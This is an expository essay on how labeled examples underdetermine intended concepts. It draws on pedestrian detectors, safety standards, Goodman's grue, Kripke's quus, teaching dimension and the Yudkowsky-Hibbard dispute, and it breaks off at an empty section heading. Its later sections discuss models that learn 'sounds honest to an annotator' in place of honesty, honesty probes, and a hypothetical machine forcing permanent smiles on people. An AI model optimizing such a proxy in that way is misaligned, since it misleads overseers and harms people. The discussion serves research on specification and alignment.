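# The gap between an intended concept and the examples used to teach it

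## Teaching a concept by labeled examples

People who use machine learning to recognize pedestrians, harmful requests or honest answers rarely supply a full definition of the concept. Instead, they collect examples, label them, and train a program until its outputs match the labels. The examples are finite, but the concept has to cover cases that nobody has collected. Because of this gap between the intended concept and the examples used to teach it, a program can match every label and still sort a new case in a way its makers didn't want.

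Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, describe a minimal automated braking system with two parts. The braking controller is ordinary deterministic code that applies the brakes when a pedestrian is within a set distance. The pedestrian detector is a trained model that classifies camera images and outputs a confidence level with each classification. An engineer can write the controller down in full. A car moving at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h) that slows by 7 meters per second every second needs v²/2a = 14 meters to stop. There is no comparable formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers use a training set instead. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) likewise write, in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, that engineers can usually state mathematically what they want from control but not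 from perception, where the training data form an "implicit specification".

Bennaceur's group searched a driving simulator for scenarios in which the car failed to brake properly. The scenarios they found involved children who appeared small in the image, bad weather, and pedestrians crossing from left to right. These were failures of the whole system, so they do not prove what the detector had learned, but the direction someone walks is not part of what people mean by "pedestrian".

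### Inputs, labels and new cases

The standard method is supervised learning. Each input x (here an image) comes with a label y ("pedestrian" or "no pedestrian"), which is the only part of the procedure that indicates what counts as a pedestrian. The program is a function h_θ(x) whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Training searches for parameters that bring this function "as close as possible to the target function", in the words of *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries. A loss function measures each mismatch between output and label as a number, and the procedure repeatedly shifts θ slightly in a direction that lowers that number, going through the training set many times.

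*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers usually divide their labeled data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to help make choices such as the number of layers in a neural network. They hold back the test set until the end, as a proxy for new data. If the detector labels 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly, its held-out accuracy is 97%. The new cases it then processes on the road have no labels.

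Held-out accuracy measures agreement with the labels. The test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, and the same people labeled both. If those people did not label anyone in a wheelchair, a detector that misses wheelchair users loses no accuracy on the test.

In logic, the extension of a concept is the set of all cases to which it applies. Logicians often count only actual cases, but possible ones also matter for a learner, since a detector will have to sort images that nobody has taken yet. The intension is the condition that puts a case in the set, roughly what a definition tries to state. A traffic law gives an intension in words and leaves drivers and courts to work out the extension. A training set instead gives a finite sample of cases from inside and outside the extension, without stating the condition. From that sample, the training procedure has to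 produce something that can determine which cases belong in the extension.

### Why nobody has written the rule down

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify a component completely and then check each stage of the design against the stage above it. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, pointed out that this doesn't work for object recognition, because it is impossible to describe all objects and their classes. Developers instead gather samples, which serve as a partial specification. An implementation that handles the samples correctly is basically correct for the purposes of the standard, but it may still not meet the safety goal.

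Their warning example involves no learning. The designers of an airbag had represented "accident" as acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. A pothole produced that acceleration, and the airbag fired and caused an accident. The error was in the designers' stand-in for the concept, which the engineers had implemented correctly.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, wrote that recognizing a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because there is evidence that rules can only partly define people's everyday categories, which also need examples. They accepted that a top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete. The difficulty comes in refining it into a condition that a machine or an inspector can check.

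A year later Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to do the refining. They began with a test for when to use machine learning at all. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes as an ordinary programming task, since laser and radar sensors plus some signal processing will do it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" does not, because nobody knows the complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions. What they could offer was one condition of each kind:

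- An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is a pedestrian. This is meant as a sufficient condition. It is not a necessary one, because people sit in wheelchairs, lack an arm, or have their heads hidden behind something.
- A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. This is meant as a necessary condition, and plainly not a sufficient one.

The two concede that even these hold only "with high likelihood". A shop-window mannequin, for example, has the legs, arms, torso and head, so elsewhere in the report they suggest a separate rule about store windows to exclude mannequins. The height limit had been 9 feet in the 2017 paper.

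The deeper problem is the vocabulary. In logic, the first condition says roughly that there exist parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h of the image such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), and the parts connect in the right way. To apply this to an array of pixels, a program needs a test for Leg that works even when the leg is inside a long skirt or half behind a parked car. So the formula defines one term that has no complete definition for pixels using four others that have none either. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. They mention a wire-frame model of the body that can be matched against an image as a way out, but developers train that model partly from examples.

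Delseny's group ran into the same regress with a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. The engineer can replace "pedestrian" with "person", but the dictionary entry for "person" leads to "human", and one term replaces another "without ever reaching a fixed point". In a footnote, they add that the first definition may have been invalid as well as ambiguous. Invalidity is a different fault and in some ways a worse one, because an engineer could hope to reduce ambiguity by being more precise, but a more precise test for "going on foot" would exclude wheelchair users more reliably.

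Legislators have also had to define "pedestrian", and their definitions differ. The New York State Senate's *Section 130 Pedestrian* defines one as "any person afoot or in a wheelchair". FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* includes anyone using a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle, so a skateboarder appears to be a pedestrian in Los Angeles but not in Buffalo. California also includes the rider of a motorized tricycle if a physical disability prevents that person from otherwise moving about as a pedestrian. That clause would be useless as an instruction to someone labeling photographs, because a photograph can't establish whether the rider meets the condition.

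Delseny and colleagues grant that any definition outside mathematics has the same weakness. The problem is worse in machine learning because the terms of the specification ("human") are far removed from what the system has to work with (an image). Engineers can sometimes avoid the concept altogether. A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this approach wherever it suffices, but note that it doesn't when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and it matters which is the person. Partial rules also help. One such rule is that shifting the contents of an image one pixel to the right must never change the label. This constrains the detector on a potentially infinite set of images, which no list of examples can do.

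The argument allows that a rule exists. In one sense every trained detector is a complete rule, since it produces an answer for any image, but people cannot read that rule and compare it with what they meant. Salay and Czarnecki scored the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this weighted score, about half of the methods no longer apply without a specification, even if the component's inner workings can be inspected.

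Enlarging a training set does not make it a specification. There are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, and a billion labeled examples cover at most 10^9 of them. Most of those images are noise that a car will never encounter. Even so, as Salay and Czarnecki argue, a training set is necessarily incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent future inputs, and dangerous cases are often rare. The problem persists, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, lists the lack of a well-defined specification first among new challenges.

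### Four links between intention and behavior

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, separate the behavior that people intend, the behavior they specify and the behavior they end up implementing, and observe that any two of these can diverge. With labeled examples there is one more stage, because someone has to do the labeling. That makes a chain of four links:

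1. The intended concept: what the people who commission the training want the label to pick out, including in cases they have not thought of.
2. The labeling guideline: the written instructions for applying the label.
3. The labels that annotators, who may be people or other models, in fact assign.
4. The learned concept: the rule the trained system follows when it sorts new cases.

Suppose a car fails to brake for someone crossing the road in a wheelchair. The mistake could have entered at any of the four.

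The company may have intended the wrong concept. Perhaps its engineers wanted to include only people on foot because they assumed another module would handle anything on wheels, but that module covers only cars and bicycles. (For some road users, such as a child half off a scooter, the intended concept may not determine whether they count.) Or the intention may have been fine and the guideline wrong, because whoever drafted it copied the dictionary. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) gives an idea of what a careful specification might have to list: pose, activity, clothing, lighting, and how much of the body is hidden. The guidelines behind driving datasets also have to specify which category each kind of road user belongs in.

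Alternatively, the guideline may have been clear, but an annotator working through dim night-time images may have mistaken the wheelchair's wheels for a bicycle's. Abrecht and colleagues warn that bad labels can put systematic errors into the model and also make its evaluation unreliable. Finally, the model may have learned the wrong concept even though every label was right. Fewer wheelchair users than walkers appear on the street, and therefore in the data, so a detector that in effect responds to upright outlines would lose very little accuracy on the training set.

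These failures all have the same effect on the person in the road, but they need different fixes, and some fixes make things worse. For example, training on another million images labeled under the dictionary guideline would teach the model more thoroughly to exclude wheelchair users.

Real failures are harder to assign to one link in the chain. On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several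 times. Streetsblog (2019) quoted the investigators' explanation that the system "never classified her as a pedestrian" because there was no crosswalk where she crossed, and that the design included no consideration for jaywalkers. Presumably everyone at Uber understood that a person crossing outside a crosswalk is still a pedestrian. The investigators' explanation suggests a fault in the design, near the top of the chain, but leaves open how much the training examples contributed.

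### Harmful and honest

The same problem arises in text. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant that refuses harmful requests and gives honest answers, and they teach both concepts, harmfulness and honesty, largely through examples.

Neither concept is visible in the text alone. A worried parent, a nursing student and someone planning a poisoning may all ask, in identical words, how much of a common painkiller damages the liver. Honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes, but an annotator sees only the statement and can at best check whether it is true. Delseny's group included a similar case in its examples of the distance between a concept and the available data, pairing an "opinion" with a piece of text as well as "human" with an image.

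Developers often teach such concepts through a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. To create its training data, annotators compare two answers, A and B, to the same question and choose the better one. The usual training method predicts that they will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, and adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Each comparison records which answer seemed better, but not why, or whether both were harmful.

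Researchers also try to detect concepts inside a model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of these numbers, trained to detect whether some property is present. A probe for dishonesty learns from activations that researchers have labeled as coming from honest or dishonest statements. It therefore learns its own concept, and the four links apply to it too.

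Probes are often graded by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three dishonest statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.2. The dishonest statement scores higher in five of the six possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking 0. The labels determine which cases count as positive or negative. If the annotators marked all false statements as dishonest, including sincere mistakes, a probe that detects only falsehood can score 1.

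## Why a finite set of examples fits many concepts

Even when every label is right, the learned concept can differ from the intended one, because several concepts fit the same labels but diverge on unlabeled cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Counting the concepts

Suppose a toy detector registers only four yes-or-no attributes of whatever is in front of the car: whether it is upright, is moving, has wheels, and is taller than a meter. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible cases. For counting purposes, a concept is a choice of which cases to include. Each case can be in or out, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 concepts, most of which nobody would ever use.

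An annotator now labels ten of the cases, which rules out every concept that disagrees with any of those labels. Each of the other six cases can still be in or out, so 2^6 = 64 concepts remain. One of the six might be something tall, moving and on wheels but not upright, such as a person in a wheelchair. Of the 64 concepts, 32 include this case and 32 exclude it, because each concept that includes it can be paired with one that differs only in this case. The ten labels have eliminated 99.9% of the concepts, but the remaining ones are evenly split on each unlabeled case.

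In general, n binary attributes give 2^n cases and 2^(2^n) concepts, and labels on k distinct cases leave 2^(2^n − k) concepts that fit. Exactly half of these include any given unlabeled case, however many other cases are labeled. When 15 of the 16 cases in the toy example are labeled, two concepts remain, and they differ only on the last case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) that forty yes-or-no attributes fit in five bytes but can describe more than a trillion different cases. Since a concept can include or exclude each case, there are more than two to the trillionth power possible concepts. A learner that ruled out none of them in advance could not classify any case until it had been shown the answer for that case.

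### The premise that fails

It is tempting to conclude that a learner can only guess about new cases. Written out, the argument for that conclusion is:

1. The labels are correct, but at least one possible case has no label.
2. Of all the concepts that fit the labels, exactly half include that case.
3. Every concept is open to the learner, and nothing except the labels makes it end up with one rather than another.
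4. Therefore the learner is as likely to be wrong about the case as right.

The first premise holds for any practical training set, and the second is arithmetic. The third is false for every learner that anyone has built. A neural network with a billion parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^32,000,000,000 possible settings, so it can represent at most that many concepts. The 2^10,000 black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels allow 2^(2^10,000) concepts, so the network can represent only a tiny fraction of them, however long it trains. Training also favors some of the concepts in that fraction over others, because it starts from particular settings and changes them in small steps.

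Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of the concepts that fit its examples over the others. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with the concept "good day for tennis", an example adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell. A day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak). That makes 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. If the learner considers only rules that fix some attributes and leave the others open, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind", it has 109 to choose from, including one that rejects every day.

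The learner then sees three examples. A sunny, warm, humid day is good in both strong and weak wind, while a rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind is bad. These three labels leave 2^21, or about 2.1 million, of the unrestricted concepts, but only six of the 109 rules. All six reject every cold day without sun, including seven kinds of day that the learner has never seen. Those seven predictions depend on both the restriction and the examples.

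"Sunny or warm" also fits the three examples, but it isn't one of the 109 rules, so a learner restricted to those rules can't learn it from any number of examples. When the intended rule is available, learning can be quick. Yudkowsky calculates that if each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, 64 examples are enough to find one rule of this kind over forty attributes, while an unrestricted learner would need a trillion. On this view, learning "is nearly all inductive bias", in the sense that the bias excludes far more concepts than the evidence does.

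Counting the concepts that fit a set of examples shows that labels alone never decide an unlabeled case. The learner's bias decides it, so the count does not imply that learners guess. How often that bias agrees with what people intended depends on the particular learner and concept, and counting cannot measure it.

### Grue: which predicates to project

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle that complicates the obvious suggestion of building learners that prefer simple concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains it with a gemologist who studies emeralds. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before the start of 2040 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is therefore both green and grue.

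If the notebook supports "all emeralds are green", it seems to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first generalization implies that an emerald first examined in 2041 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. The word "grue" groups emeralds in an unfamiliar way, without implying that any emerald changes color.

Goodman asked which predicates people may project, that is, extend from examined cases to unexamined ones. Grammar doesn't settle this. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the others are, although the two inferences have the same form.

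In 1947, Rudolf Carnap replied that predicates whose definitions mention a particular time or place should be excluded. This would rule out "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before t and blue otherwise, but keep "green". Goodman answered that whether a predicate's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker Carnap's rule would exclude "green" and keep "grue".

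A program that favors short rules has the same problem. If its data have one column for the date of examination and another with the entries "grue" and "bleen", then "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter rule, because "all emeralds are green" needs both columns. In practice, engineers give their programs camera images, and a camera responds to wavelengths regardless of the date. That favors "green", but because of how people build cameras, not because of the examples.

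Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green", and other predicates that apply to the same things, to generalize from observed cases to new ones, and have hardly ever used "grue" this way. "Green" is therefore better entrenched, and when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched predicates. This describes how people choose predicates but doesn't guarantee that they choose well. A program trained only on images also has no history of such generalizations to rely on, whereas one trained on human writing has been exposed to an enormous one.

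Some of that bias can be learned. Goodman used the word "overhypothesis" for a generalization about generalizations, such as "things with the same name tend to have the same shape". A child who has learned this can correctly apply a new noun to other objects after seeing one example. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) cites an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape, and then preferred shape when sorting new objects.

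Cacioli looked for the same step in small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, trained on an artificial language in which things with the same name shared a shape but varied in color and texture. When tested on nouns from training, the models chose the right shape over a wrong one every time. On new nouns they scored 50–52%, where guessing gives 50%. Cacioli concludes that they had not formed the overhypothesis. But the test probably can't show that, because the models seem to have been given no example of each new noun's shape, and without one any learner could only guess.

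### Quus: whether anything fixes what was meant

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle that resembles Goodman's but is about what a person means by a word. Define "x quus y" as x + y when both numbers are below 57, and as 5 otherwise. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57, so that every sum they have done fits both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A skeptic objects that in the past they meant quus by "plus", and so should now answer 5.

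So far, the example has the same structure as grue, with numbers in place of colors. But Goodman assumed that everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean and asked which to project, while Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that someone meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the challenge remains even if the person makes no arithmetic mistakes, has a perfect memory, and has full access to every fact about their own past mind and behavior. The challenge is to find one of those facts that singles out addition and also shows why the person should answer 125. Pointing to an instruction learned at school doesn't help, since the skeptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

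Both puzzles apply to the pedestrian detector. Goodman's is about the learner, which may project the wrong concept even if the company's engineers had a definite one in mind. Kripke's is about the engineers. Their intended concept is supposed to cover cases they have not thought of, such as the rider of some vehicle not yet invented. The skeptic asks what in their heads or their past usage could already have settled whether that rider is a pedestrian.

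Many philosophers have tried to explain what a person means by "plus" in terms of dispositions, or what the person would say if asked. This approach appeals to engineers, who can ask whoever commissioned the training about a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the main objections. One is that some numbers are too long for any human to add, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it could never get there intact. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would not have to become a different sort of thing to break there, while a person who added such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

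A second objection matters more for labeling. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, 28 is the correct answer to the question as that person understands it, so they have made no mistake. By the same reasoning, annotators who regularly overlook wheelchair users in dark images would be correctly applying a concept of pedestrian that excludes wheelchair users at night. Jared Warren has proposed counting only what people would say in normal conditions, when they are clearheaded. Critics answer that "normal" conditions would have to be ones that guarantee correct answers, and that no one can specify those conditions without assuming what the person meant.

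David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, to add each time is to go on in the same way, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so a person's usage is taken to mean adding by default. The same reasoning favors green over grue, which makes it one of the few replies that address both puzzles. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness can cover both colors and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean without first working out which properties are natural.

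Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, conceded that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition. He proposed that a community can still legitimately say that a person means addition if the person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. Boghossian and others consider this position unstable, because saying when such a statement is appropriate means stating a rule, and the skeptic has already rejected facts about rules. Others, including Colin McGinn, hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that can't be explained in other terms, and that Kripke dismissed this option too quickly.

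The dispute is still open, but it is no reason to prefer definitions to examples, because the skeptic's challenge applies to both. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". A narrower, practical lesson is that when a team says what it "really meant" about a case it had never considered, it may be reporting a decision it has just made.

### How many examples a good teacher needs

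*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a concept as the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to convey it. The teacher knows the target concept and the class of concepts the learner is considering, and chooses examples until the target is the only concept in the class that fits them. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it.

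If a concept on a line of 100 points must include every point from some threshold upward, a teacher needs two examples to teach the threshold 42, with point 41 labeled as outside the concept and point 42 as inside. One example is enough if the concept includes every point (point 1 is inside) or none (point 100 is outside). If the concept can instead be any subset of the 100 points, the teacher has to label all 100, because any unlabeled point leaves two subsets that fit the labels, one with that point and one without it.

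A class can require many examples to teach even when it contains few concepts. Goldman and Kearns describe a class made up of the concept that includes every point and, for each point, a concept that includes all points but that one. On a line of 100 points, this class has 101 concepts, as many as the class of thresholds and far fewer than the 2^100 subsets. A teacher can teach any concept that leaves out a point with one example, by showing the point it leaves out. Teaching the concept that includes every point takes all 100 examples, because each example rules out only one rival. If the learner stops considering that one concept, the teaching dimension of the class drops from 100 to 1.

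"Pedestrian" is closer to this class than to a threshold. The intended concept includes people on foot, in wheelchairs, on crutches, in costume or carrying a ladder. Each rival concept leaves out just one of these groups. A million photographs of people walking do not rule out "everyone except people in wheelchairs".

Teaching dimension also describes the best case, in which a teacher picks the two most informative points. Most training sets aren't chosen that way. Someone who labels 50 of the 100 points at random has about a 25% chance of including both 41 and 42. The learner will usually still get close to the threshold, since the nearest labeled points on either side are unlikely to be far from it. But with the exceptions class, labeling half the points at random rules out only half the rivals.

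On a continuous line, there are infinitely many possible thresholds between any two labeled points, so no finite set of examples can identify a single threshold for a learner that keeps every threshold consistent with them. Liu and Zhu (2015) note in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that two examples are enough for a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier which on a line puts the boundary halfway between the closest examples with opposite labels. To teach the threshold 42, the teacher can label 41 as out and 43 as in. The learner's bias toward the midpoint narrows the possibilities to one threshold, but the teacher has to know about that bias to choose examples that produce the right one. Labeling 41 as out and 47 as in would be equally correct but would teach the threshold 44.

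More flexible learners generally need more teaching. In *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, Simon and Telle (2023) studied learners that begin with a probability for each concept and update it as examples arrive. They proved that, loosely speaking, these learners need more examples when concepts are added to their class, and fewer when the teacher can also choose from new kinds of observation.

### What the choice of examples reveals

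A learner can also draw conclusions from how someone chose the examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The player sees a few random numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept. Eight people played, rating 30 test numbers in each round.

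After seeing only 16, participants were unsure about almost every number, though they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain, rating powers of two close to 1 and all other numbers close to 0. The examples do not entail this, since all four also fit "even numbers" and "numbers below 80".

Tenenbaum explained the jump with what he called the size principle, which assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If the concept h has |h| members, each member comes up with probability 1/|h|, so a given series of n examples has probability (1/|h|)^n. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so a single 16 is 50/6, or about 8.3, times as likely under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". For four examples the ratio is 8.3 to the fourth power, or about 4,800, because someone drawing at random from the even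 numbers is very unlikely to get four powers of two in a row.

| Concept | Members up to 100 | Probability of drawing 16 | Probability of drawing 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers below 80 | 79 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 39 million |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6.25 million |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 256 |

The last row shows that the size principle can choose among sensible concepts, but something else has to rule out the rest. The smallest concept that fits is always the list of the examples themselves, and here it beats "powers of two" by a factor of five. The players never seriously considered it. Tenenbaum's model avoids it because he gave the model only 5,083 concepts that people find plausible, such as odd numbers, multiples of ten and unbroken ranges.

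With both parts, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in the players' ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle. Eight players is a small sample, but Tenenbaum found the same pattern when people learned new words. People who saw three Dalmatians labeled "blickets" extended the word to other Dalmatians but not to dogs in general.

The inference is only as reliable as its assumption about how the examples were chosen. If someone picks examples without regard to the concept and labels them afterward, as annotators do with footage from a car's camera, the factor 1/|h| disappears and all the concepts that fit are equally likely to have produced the labels. A wrong assumption about sampling can badly mislead a learner. Suppose one pedestrian in 50 in a city uses a wheelchair, and a training set shows 1,000 pedestrians, none of them in a wheelchair. If these were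 random pedestrians, the chance of that would be about 2 in a billion, and the learner would have strong grounds to conclude that wheelchair users don't count as pedestrians. But if the photos were taken on a footbridge that can be reached only by stairs, that conclusion would be wrong.

### The dispute over "Magical Categories"

The best-known argument about what this means for AI began with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to give intelligent machines an unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them.

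Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with such values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused him of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of pursuing them, with a particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a passage in which Hibbard also called it contradictory to suppose that the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

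Yudkowsky and Hibbard continued their debate on public mailing lists. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that his criticism applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified "different algorithm" that did not have the problem. Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only failures of specific and primitive systems.

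Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) tried to state the general problem. Its main point against Hibbard is that telling two things apart is different from deciding whether the same word covers both. A program can distinguish a photograph of a face from a picture of a molecular smiley by comparing pixels, but that doesn't settle whether both are smiles. People can tell the *Mona Lisa* from a living woman and still agree that she is smiling. Hibbard's supposed contradiction therefore disappears, because a machine could distinguish faces from molecular smileys and still have learned a concept that covers both.

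The essay then makes the counting argument for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Yudkowsky imagines a training set of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, followed by a later world that also contains galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the training set puts the smiley faces with the smiles, and another puts them with the cats and boats. Which of these the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and which is correct depends on what people want. (Yudkowsky also tells the story of a tank detector that had learned to recognize cloudy days, while admitting that it may never have happened.)

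Yudkowsky argues that some of the missing information is not in the data at all. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public controversy. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder, because the considerations people argued about in her case played no part in sorting the ancient ones. This is a stronger claim than saying the sample is too small, since more pictures from ancient Greece would not help.

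In the 2020s, critics returned to the essay with evidence unavailable in 2008. Yudkowsky had mocked the hope that a neural network could learn everything people wanted from a simple word like "good" by seeing some examples. He compared it to training a network on winning and losing chess games and expecting it to play well. Networks trained on records of games now play chess, and the leading chess program, Stockfish, evaluates positions with a neural network. Language models apply words like "smile" and "good" to unfamiliar cases much as people do. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it gave the answer that Yudkowsky had expected a machine to miss. Such results would be nearly impossible if learners were choosing from a vast range of concepts without any helpful bias. The critics concluded that little can be inferred from counting arguments about real networks,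 whose biases turned out much better than Yudkowsky had assumed.

The smiley test is weak evidence, because the example had been on the web for well over a decade and discussion of it may have been in the model's training data. The general pattern is much stronger evidence, and it contradicts the essay's suggestion that induction from human data can't convey the boundaries of such concepts. It also fits the failure of the third premise above, since nobody starts a language model's safety training from a blank state. By then the model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people have projected "green", "harmful" and "honest" over and over and "grue" almost never. Annotators are then choosing among concepts that the model mostly already has, which takes far fewer labels than building a concept from pixels.

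Defenders of the essay reply that a model can have the intended concept without the training set singling it out. A model trained on a wide range of text can represent "honest", but also "sounds honest to an annotator" and "matches what most people believe". Examples that all three concepts would label the same way don't distinguish between them, however well the model understands each. The defenders add that the smiley test is ambiguous in the same way, because a machine that aimed only at answers people rate highly would also say that molecular smiley faces are a bad idea. Critics fairly respond that predicting people's ratings requires a grasp of what people care about, so the complexity of human values evidently did not prevent machines from learning about them. Both sides can be right, since the critics are talking about what the model has learned and the defenders about which concept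 its training selects.

A model that can apply a concept correctly may not act on it. If a model answers that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, this shows only that it can classify the example correctly. In Hibbard's design, a learned classifier would also supply the reward for everything the machine did, and the machine's makers would have to show separately that it acted on the same concept it used to answer questions.

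Even if a machine learns exactly the concept its designers chose, the result could be terrible if they chose the wrong one. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. It behaves well while pleasing people is the only way it can produce smiles, but once it is powerful enough, it fixes their faces into permanent smiles. The machine has learned the concept correctly, but its designers have used a sign of what they wanted in place of the thing itself, as with the airbag that fired at a pothole.

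## Training sets in which two concepts always agree

In a famous story about machine learning, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train the network on half of each. It classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, where it does no better than chance. Someone notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

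The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, found no original source. The versions contradict each other on almost everything. In some, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty forest is under cloud. Depending on the version, the story takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War, and the giveaway is the clouds, the shadows or the film processing.

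The story of the tank-detecting network probably began with a question from an audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky about a talk on such a network in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier. At the talk, Fredkin had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his explanation. The talk may have been about a Philco-Ford project whose leader, Laveen Kanal, later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so Fredkin's explanation may have been wrong.

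### Cases with names attached

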